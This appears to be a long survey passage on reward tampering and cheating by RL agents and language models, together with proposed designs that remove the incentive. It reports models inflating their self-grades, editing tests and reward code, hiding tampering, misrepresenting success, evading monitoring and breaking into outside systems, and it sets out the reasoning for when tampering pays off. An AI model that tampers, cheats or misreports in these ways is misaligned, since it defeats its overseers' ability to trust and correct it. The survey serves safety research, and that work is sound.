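Normalisation can also make a tiny capped reward dominate training, as Wang (2026) found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based world. The agents earned 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward for predicting what they would see next. Like Metoyer's, the small reward cancelled out from step to step, so its total could never exceed 0.1. Yet whenever this reward stayed in place under the usual normalisation, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

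When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ mainly in the small reward, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Making the small reward ten times smaller therefore didn't help. Removing only the division did help, and the agents then performed about as well as agents without the extra reward. Wang's agents were gaming their reward rather than tampering with it, and they used a different algorithm from Metoyer's. But a frequent, strictly limited reward outweighed a rare and much larger one, and Metoyer suspects the same happened in DoorKey.

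## Do language models tamper with their own reward?

A language model working as an agent can read files, run programs and edit code, possibly including the code that calculates its reward. Its training text covers reward functions, so unlike the agents in REALab, it doesn't have to discover its reward process by accident.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether minor kinds of cheating could lead a language model to tamper with its own reward. They trained models on a curriculum of tasks with steadily more serious opportunities to cheat, starting with one where a model could earn reward by flattering the user and ending with one where it could edit the code that set its reward.

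*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and also tried to hide it in 7 of those 45. Denison and colleagues had built the tasks to offer opportunities for tampering, so this rate is weak evidence of how often models would tamper in ordinary use.

Even a rare behaviour can matter during training, because the updates can reinforce it. At the same rate, tampering would occur in about 137 episodes of a 100,000-episode run.

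### A model that grades its own work

Developers often have a model evaluate its own answers, for example by criticising a draft and then rewriting it. Some turn these criticisms into training data. Africa and Ting tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself becomes its reward.

They began by working out when controlling the reward beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the argument needs three conditions:

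1. Some tampering action brings an expected reward of 1, the maximum.
2. Every action that sticks to the task has an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1.
3. The tampering action is available in every state.

An agent that tampers at every step has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can exceed. Suppose it instead does the task for one step and then follows the best possible policy. Its return is at most

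r + γ/(1 − γ).

Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), an agent that does one step of honest work before tampering loses at least 1 − r. With γ at 0.99 and r at 0.8, for example, the agent gets 100 by always tampering and at most 99.8 by doing the task first. This minimum loss doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should tamper.

This attempt can't fail and needs no preparation, so under the threshold formula, any gap between honest reward and the maximum is enough to justify it.

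A model that writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1 meets these conditions if the grade is its reward and its answers are imperfect. It can give every answer a 1, even a nonsense one.

Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored each summary by how closely its wording matched a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and there were three versions of the training:

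- In the control version, the reward was the external score.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grade version, the model's own grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grade versions used the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from the model's control of the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade version rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average self-grade minus the average accuracy) reached about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but a model can learn to do a task and cheat at the same time. Mistral got 75 percent of the arithmetic right while still inflating its grades.

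The training rule helps explain why accuracy stagnated. Each update strengthened the answer and the grade together, according to how far the reward exceeded its recent average, so a high grade reinforced the answer before it, good or bad. Once nearly every grade was 1, the reward hardly differed from its average, and the model had little to learn from.

Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the inflation on arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear. On summaries, inflation fell only to about 0.55. Africa and Ting attribute the remainder to overconfidence, but some of it may come from the measure, ROUGE, which can score a good summary poorly because it uses different words from the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.7 isn't necessarily wrong.

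The experiment shows that small models readily use control of their reward when researchers give it to them, but not that they would seek that control themselves. Africa and Ting also warn that cutting the link between self-assigned grades and reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

The model's self-grade always became its reward, which could not exceed 1. A small change would introduce longer odds and larger rewards: the training software could accept the grade with probability p and otherwise give a reward of 0. Llama's summaries receive about 0.20 when graded honestly, so writing a 1 would give a higher expected reward if p were above 0.2. If an accepted grade could be worth 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1 in 5,000. But at those odds, even a model that tried in all 500 rounds would have only about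 a 10 percent chance of succeeding once.

### The tomato bucket in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds to text, including the tomato-watering world with its bucket. The researchers showed four language models the grid as rows of characters and listed the available actions, but did not describe the task or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. As in the original, the observed score depends on how many plants look watered, while the hidden score depends on how many are actually watered.

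| Model | Observed score (maximum about 55) | Hidden score (maximum about 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct has the same score in both columns, so it evidently gained nothing from the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps between the two columns for the GPT models consistent with those models exploiting the bucket. But GPT-5-mini reached only about a quarter of the maximum observed score, so it can't have spent most of its time under the bucket.

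The model may not have been trying to cheat, either. Nobody had told it to water tomatoes, and a model exploring an unlabelled grid will sometimes step on a strange tile. Good scores can also be accidental. In a grid that tests whether agents let people switch them off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored extremely well because it misidentified the interruption tile as something to collect and moved onto it.

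Çağatan and Zhao tested how much the missing instructions mattered in another world, a small racetrack where an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction, so a capable model can work out the task from the grid. Çağatan and Zhao didn't repeat this test in the tomato world.

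They also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the worlds. On the racetrack, the two largest learned the back-and-forth trick. Their observed score rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0. Training created this gap, since the models had done badly on both scores beforehand.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' competence. They argue that a model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, and training strengthens this habit before the model has ever completed a lap. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more detailed feedback on individual steps, each in some of the worlds, but none solved the problem. These training runs left out the tomato world, so they are evidence about gaming rather than tampering. They didn't test whether training would send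 the models to the bucket more often.

### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on small tasks might go on to tamper with more important things. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this risk, using training that resembled its production runs. Models that learned to exploit the rewards for coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. Ozer and colleagues report that these models attempted sabotage in 12 percent of cases in one evaluation involving safety research. Weakening safety research could make tampering harder to detect, though it isn't itself wireheading.

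*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. On new tasks where cheating would do more harm, the model's rate of cheating rose from 28 to 78 percent. Because the researchers showed the model how to cheat, the result is better evidence of how far cheating spreads than of how a model would learn to cheat in the first place.

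Cheating can be hard to produce by reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt that used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and proved more difficult than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalised it much more readily than Qwen 3 did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5.

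How far ahead such a model looks also matters. Ozer and colleagues mention a study of reward-seeking models that found no evidence of general self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode. Cohen's argument that an agent would guard its reward against people depends on rewards far in the future. A model that seeks reward only within the current episode could still edit a test, but would have little reason to stop anyone from repairing it the next day.

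### Tests, graders and the training reward

Most reports of cheating by language models come from evaluations, which measure what a finished model can do. The scores normally have no effect on the model. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes cheating on evaluations from reward hacking during training, when a high score changes what the model does next. It also notes that released models may have learned to exploit loopholes during training.

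| What the model does | Does it change how the score is produced? | What it amounts to if the score is used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer online | No | Gaming |
| Writes a program that returns the expected test results without solving the problem | No | Gaming |
| Edits the tests or the grading program | Yes | Tampering |
| Gives itself full marks when its own grade is the reward | Yes | Tampering, with control that the designers gave it |
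| Overwrites the reward in the training software's memory | Yes | Tampering in the narrowest sense |

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a programming benchmark in which agents can easily hard-code the expected results or edit the test files. They tried three ways of detecting this: tests hidden from the agent, a language model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

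The main practical difference between editing a test and overwriting the training reward is access. Coding agents often have permission to edit the tests, because fixing tests can be part of the job. The software that updates the model's weights can run on other machines, where the agent has no permissions. A model that edits a test during training has still tampered with its reward, since the reward depends on the test, but its designers can keep the edit from affecting the reward by grading with a clean copy of the tests.

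A model that edits a test during an evaluation gains no reward for it. It may have learned the habit in training, or it may aim to pass tests whether or not it is being trained. Cheating on evaluations is therefore indirect evidence about wireheading. It shows that a model will interfere with a score, but not that it seeks reward or could tamper with the reward used in its training.

### How often do current models cheat?

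In early December 2026, news outlets reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for several models and some details of the method.

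| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes the percentages as shares of scenarios, but 0.8 percent of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is much too large to be noise.

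Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, along with reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which is bad behaviour but doesn't tamper with the scorer. So the rate of tampering in these tests can't be higher than the rates in the table and is probably lower.

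An earlier set of tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, lets models skip a checking step, infer answers from nearby data or alter functions used in the evaluation. The 13 models tested cheated at rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model.

Harder tasks seem to produce more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they passed honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. All but one of the models cheated, by searching the internet for published solutions, reading files that held the answers or probing the system running the test.

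The rates also depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

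This work covered one task over a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, a low score may partly reflect how well it recognises tests. On a wider benchmark that peralice helps to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's results. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. It said it had used numbers slightly different from those in its code, and peralice at first thought the grader's warnings were mistaken.

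*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work rather than in tests. About 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it and said that the tests were converted. These sessions had no training reward to capture, but the same behaviour in training would have raised the observed reward if the grader had accepted the agent's claim.

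### When honest work earns nothing

The threshold formula predicts that models will cheat most on tasks they can't do. If the honest return H is close to zero and a failed attempt to cheat carries no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one case. In the institute's tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, following rules about which systems it may attack. The institute set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model then ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

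Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods also matter. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

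In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions. Ozer and colleagues note that the agents looked for other routes after meeting difficult or impossible tasks. The agents were trying to get a better score on an evaluation, so this isn't a case of seizing a training reward either, although they did far more harm than an agent that edits its own tests. Ozer and colleagues also simulated incidents of this kind, using assumed probabilities for each stage. Researchers can use such a simulation to compare safeguards under those assumptions, but not to determine how likely another incident is.

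There is some direct evidence that a model's expected chances of success affect whether it cheats. *Why do models task game* changed DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points, and found that these beliefs affected whether it gamed a task. They correspond roughly to terms in the formula. A capable grader lowers the chance that cheating succeeds, and points for partial success raise the return from honest work.

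A model could respond to all of these without calculating anything, since training might have taught it that cheating is rewarded in some situations and not in others. Warnings also don't always have the effect expected from the formula. Kouremetis told models that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed the forbidden methods. Their average tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

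## Which designs remove the incentive to tamper?

A reward maximiser tampers because it compares plans by the future reward it expects, regardless of how that reward is produced. A cap makes the reward smaller, but the agent still compares plans in the same way. Other designs change what the agent evaluates, what it learns from or how far ahead it looks. Most began as theory, and researchers have tested only a few on agents that could tamper.

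### Judging the future by today's reward function

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to one of its rewards.

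If the agent's actions can change its reward function, the diagram contains two such paths:

action → tomorrow's world → tomorrow's reward

action → tomorrow's reward function → tomorrow's reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward only by changing the world. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the agent from gaining reward by changing its reward function instead. The agent predicts the world that each plan would lead to and scores it with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs.

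Suppose an agent has ten steps left and receives a reward of 1 for each step that a diamond is in the goal area. It can put the diamond there straight away, or it can spend three steps rewriting its reward function so that every situation earns a million.

| Plan | Score by the reward the agent will receive | Score by today's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function | 7 million | 0 |

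In the threshold formula, T falls from 7 million to 0 while H stays at 10, so tampering isn't worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. Writing a billion instead of a million would not change this, because today's function counts only diamonds.

Such an agent may still resist correction. In the grid where the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour does best by avoiding the user and continuing to collect rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that instead plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, gets the correction and collects diamonds. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like this, which fits the earlier result that Q-learning agents left their off switch alone. However, an agent with no interest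 in its future reward function won't protect that function from accidents either.

The argument also depends on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or programs can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the current function is badly specified, the agent will still pursue the wrong goal.

### Why the camera needs a separate remedy

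Today's reward function can only score the future world through data such as camera pictures, which the agent can interfere with. If the agent plans to tape fake diamonds to its lens, the plan gets a high score because today's function counts the fakes. The diagram still has a path from the action to the camera, the picture and then the reward.

One remedy is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can withhold reward from an agent that taped something to the lens. In the small grid, for example, the function could give reward only if the agent goes up, then right, then stops. But writing such a function requires the designer to specify the right actions in advance, which leaves little need for reinforcement learning.

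Hibbard proposes calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens should know that the diamond is fake. This works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90 percent confidence in one state over another as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour.

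Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering if its design combines belief-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation. Their result is theoretical, and they left practical implementations to later researchers.

### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses rewards as evidence instead of maximising them. The agent assumes that an unknown utility function measures how good each state of the world is, and it uses rewards to learn about that function. It then tries to bring about states with high utility.

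This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can fake the clues. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that can either stay in a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will become certain that losing is worth 1, because that reward is possible only in that case. It therefore scores this plan at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further rule, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

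Under this rule, the agent uses its knowledge of its sensors to predict how likely it is to receive each reward, and its beliefs about the utility function to predict how likely each reward is to be the true one. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might follow.

With the rigged sensor, a reward of 1 is certain to arrive but has only a 1/3 chance of being true, so the rule forbids the plan. If the agent loses with a working sensor, the expected utility is

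2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so it prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: your decision to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, but what you then see should.

They tested the rule in a toy world of 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or 3, the lowest and highest rewards. The agent chose which state to enter. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The new agent first formed beliefs about ten possible utility functions, using two states where the sensor was known to work. It then chose only among permitted actions, which all led to working sensors in most experimental settings.

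The rule forbids tampering outright, so the size of the reward doesn't matter. It also forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of rigging the sensor. Outside a toy world, almost any action has some tiny chance of ending with a faulty sensor, so the rule might leave the agent unable to do anything. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the predictions to agree on average, but leave the question open. That might allow unlikely tampering attempts again, since a one-in-a-million event barely changes an average. Their proof also covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

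### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an action that corrupts the feedback also gets credit for the corrupted feedback. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab, separates the two. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. As in ordinary approval training, each rating covers the action's long-term effects.

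Suppose a supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0. Tampering adds 1,000 to the rating received at that step, and the policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Which action the supervisor rates | Average rating of work | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent takes | 1 | 1,000 |
| One drawn separately | 501 | 500 |

With separate draws, the extra 1,000 is added to each action's ratings half the time, so it cancels out of the comparison and work stays ahead by 1. A larger corruption would also cancel, but it would slow learning. The learner has to detect a difference of 1 among ratings that are wrong by 1,000 half the time. If it averaged them, it would need about half a million ratings of each action before the typical error in the comparison fell to 1.

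In REALab, where movable blocks carry the feedback, decoupling reduced tampering for both learning algorithms. "Policy gradient" in the table means an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
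| Ordinary reward, sent securely | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The Q-learning version queries some actions more often than others, and without an extra correction for this, it tampered in 19 percent of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was another neural network, trained with access to the true reward. It was not designed to penalise tampering, so the improvement came from the decoupling. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge two problems. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent does not take, and training took roughly 100 million steps.

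Uesato and colleagues also consider their main assumption too strong for many real settings. Their proof requires tampering to raise the ratings of all actions by the same amount, but a bribed supervisor might give high ratings only to bribery. If tampering adds 1,000 only to ratings of tampering, work still gets the higher average rating as long as the policy tampers on fewer than 1 step in 1,000. If it adds a million, the limit is 1 in a million. They suspect that decoupled approval can still work in such cases if the policy rarely tampers, but how rare it must be probably depends on how much the agent can gain.

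### Checking a lesson before learning it

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski published a practical way for a trial-and-error learner to judge changes by its current values. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* treats each new experience as a change to the agent, which the agent can refuse. The method has four steps:

1. Before the main training, the agent learns a reward model and a value function from experience that contains no hacking.
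2. When a new reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of steps (5,000 by default in the grid worlds), one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores the results with the agent's present reward model and value function.
4. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

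In one test, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. It also gets a one-time reward of 50 if it keeps its tip in a certain small region for 15 steps in a row, which represents holding down a hidden button. A copy of the agent that learns from this reward starts going to the button instead of the target. The agent's current reward model was not trained on any rewards from the button, so it assigns the copy no reward for pressing it, and the agent discards the experience.

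Opryshko and his co-authors tested the check in four grid worlds and on three simulated bodies, with ten runs of each. The grid worlds included tomato watering and a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes rocks worth 10. For a four-legged "ant", a simulated sensor fault added a bonus of more than 4,000 whenever the ant hit the ground hard enough at speed. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while learners with the check did about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With the check, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long for the three simulated bodies.

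A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the first stage and trained the agent on its predictions, ignoring all later rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed in the world where the supervisor is sometimes absent, with nine of ten runs ending below the worst run trained on the true reward. The check therefore seems worth adding mainly where the first reward model contains errors.

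In the tomato world, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that tracked which plants were really watered. Otherwise the bucket would have corrupted the forecasts too, which is the same problem as with the camera. The method also depends on early experience that is free of reward hacking. In a box-pushing world, agents with no pretraining hacked their reward just as ordinary learners did, while 300 steps of pretraining prevented it in every run. If the reward model has already learned to value the wrong thing, such as the targets in CoastRunners, the check won't stop the agent from pursuing it.

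The check is more likely to catch tampering that raises the reward to a million than tampering that raises it modestly, because the larger reward differs more from the prediction. But the check controls only what the agent learns. It doesn't stop an exploring agent from pressing the button the first time, which matters if a single press does permanent damage.

### Agents that don't look far ahead

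Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about five other approaches: myopia, risk aversion, imitation, learning rewards from human behaviour, and quantilisers, which choose at random among good options.

A myopic agent gives little or no weight to later rewards. If it gives them no weight, which *Open Problems with Myopia* calls time-limited myopia, it won't spend 100 steps preparing to tamper. It will still tamper if its next action is enough, as the approval agents in REALab did when their route took them past a block. Cohen also doubts that developers will accept agents this short-sighted.

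Training on short-term rewards also may not produce a short-sighted agent. *Non-myopia stories* describes a thought experiment in which an AI is rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. If the AI works by simulating people, as a language model might, it could pick up the long-term goals of the person it is simulating.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a boxed myopic agent, which maximises reward only within the current episode. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so taking over the world would not increase its reward. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and no reward exceeds 1, even perfect control of the reward yields at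 most 1,000, and the agent has no reason to guard that control after the episode ends.

This works only if the agent understands the arrangement. If it wrongly believes that events outside the room affect its current rewards, it has a reason to influence them. To prevent this, the agent penalises models of the world that use a lot of memory, then plans with the single model that is most probable after the penalty. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that otherwise accurate models that contain this mistake need more memory than a true model. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent almost certainly settles on harmless models in the long run.

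As evidence for the memory assumption, they found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is suggestive but falls far short of establishing the assumption. The proof also doesn't cover the agent's early behaviour, though they expect the agent to learn that nothing beyond the door can earn it reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. No computer could run the full algorithm, so nobody has tested it.

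The room doesn't prevent the agent from influencing the operator during the episode. The agent may deceive the operator, because a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one. It might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and his co-authors reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving, though that assumes the operator recognises the threat and doesn't panic.

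### Preferring a sure thing

A very large reward makes a tampering attempt that is unlikely to succeed worthwhile only if the agent values reward in proportion to its size, which a risk-averse agent doesn't. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value additional resources less the more they already have. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $100.

The effect on the threshold can be large. For example, an agent might earn a return of 100 by honest work, 100 million by successful tampering and nothing if the tampering fails.

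| Value the agent gives to a return of x | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| x | 1 in a million |
| √x | 1 in 1,000 |
| ln(1 + x) | 25% |
| 1 − e^(−x/100), which never exceeds 1 | 63% |

Forethought applies the same reasoning to AIs with unintended goals. A risk-averse AI might prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could pay it not to rebel. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training AIs to be risk-averse, partly because developers can easily tell whether an AI chose the safer option and reward it accurately.

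Risk aversion doesn't help when tampering is certain to work, because there is no gamble to avoid. It can even lead an agent to tamper when honest work is the risky option. Suppose honest work returns 200 or 0 with equal probability, and tampering returns 90 for certain. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers honest work, which averages 100. A risk-averse agent that values each return at its square root scores honest work at 7.1 on average and tampering at 9.5, so it tampers.

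### Copying people

An imitator tries to do what a person would do, so it has no reward to inflate. In REALab, two kinds of imitator that received their demonstrations through a secure channel both tampered in 8 percent of episodes, with an average true return of 14.0. That is close to the agent with a secure reward. Both imitators did much worse when the demonstrations arrived through the movable blocks, which Uesato and colleagues attribute largely to the way the blocks stored the demonstrations.

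*Open Problems with Myopia* warns that an imitator would be unsafe if its copy of a person were at all imperfect, even if that person would take only safe actions. It also explains that an imitator should be short-sighted, because one that cared about its later accuracy might give a person an overly simple plan to make their next actions easier to imitate. Standard imitation training also doesn't distinguish important mistakes from trivial ones, whereas a supervisor who rates actions can give the important ones more weight.

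### Working out what people want

An agent can also infer what people want by watching them, and then pursue that. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows the true reward function and the agent has to learn it from the person's actions, so there is no reward signal to hijack. But the agent still sees those actions through its sensors, and Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that this leaves room for a similar failure.

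In their example, the agent systematically misreads what its supervisor does in one state. Suppose the supervisor tries to leave that state, but a faulty sensor shows the supervisor choosing to stay. The agent concludes that the supervisor likes it there and makes sure to remain. If the supervisor's behaviour in other states gives no information about this one, the agent can't correct the mistake. Without trying to deceive itself, it ends up in a corrupt state that looks excellent, like the robot in the shower.

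The 2017 paper also shows when an agent can avoid this problem. The agent needs to be able to learn about each state from other states. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensors give false readings in at most one of them. An ordinary learner sees a reward of 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Either reading could be false, so the true rewards might also be both 0 or both 1. If the agent can instead learn about both rewards from both states, and the readings agree, they must be correct, because the sensors are accurate in at least one state.

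More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote gives the right answer about any state that the agent can learn about from more than 2q others. With three corrupt states, seven others are enough. One is enough if the designers have made sure that it is safe, such as a laboratory whose sensors they have checked. Human stories could supply such information from almost anywhere, although Everitt and colleagues suggest that a wireheading agent might find a place where it hears only "stories about the agent's own greatness". The vote doesn't help if people mislead the agent in the same way everywhere.

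The 2021 paper adds that designers have to specify how people's actions reflect their wishes, because the agent can't learn this from its data. Assuming that people behave roughly rationally excludes tampered data, but it may also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with the right assumptions, the agent has a reason to find out more about what people want, possibly by interrogating them against their will.

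Everitt and colleagues instead propose that the agent predict what reward function its user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Nothing it does to the real reward function changes that prediction. But the agent may ignore a later correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.
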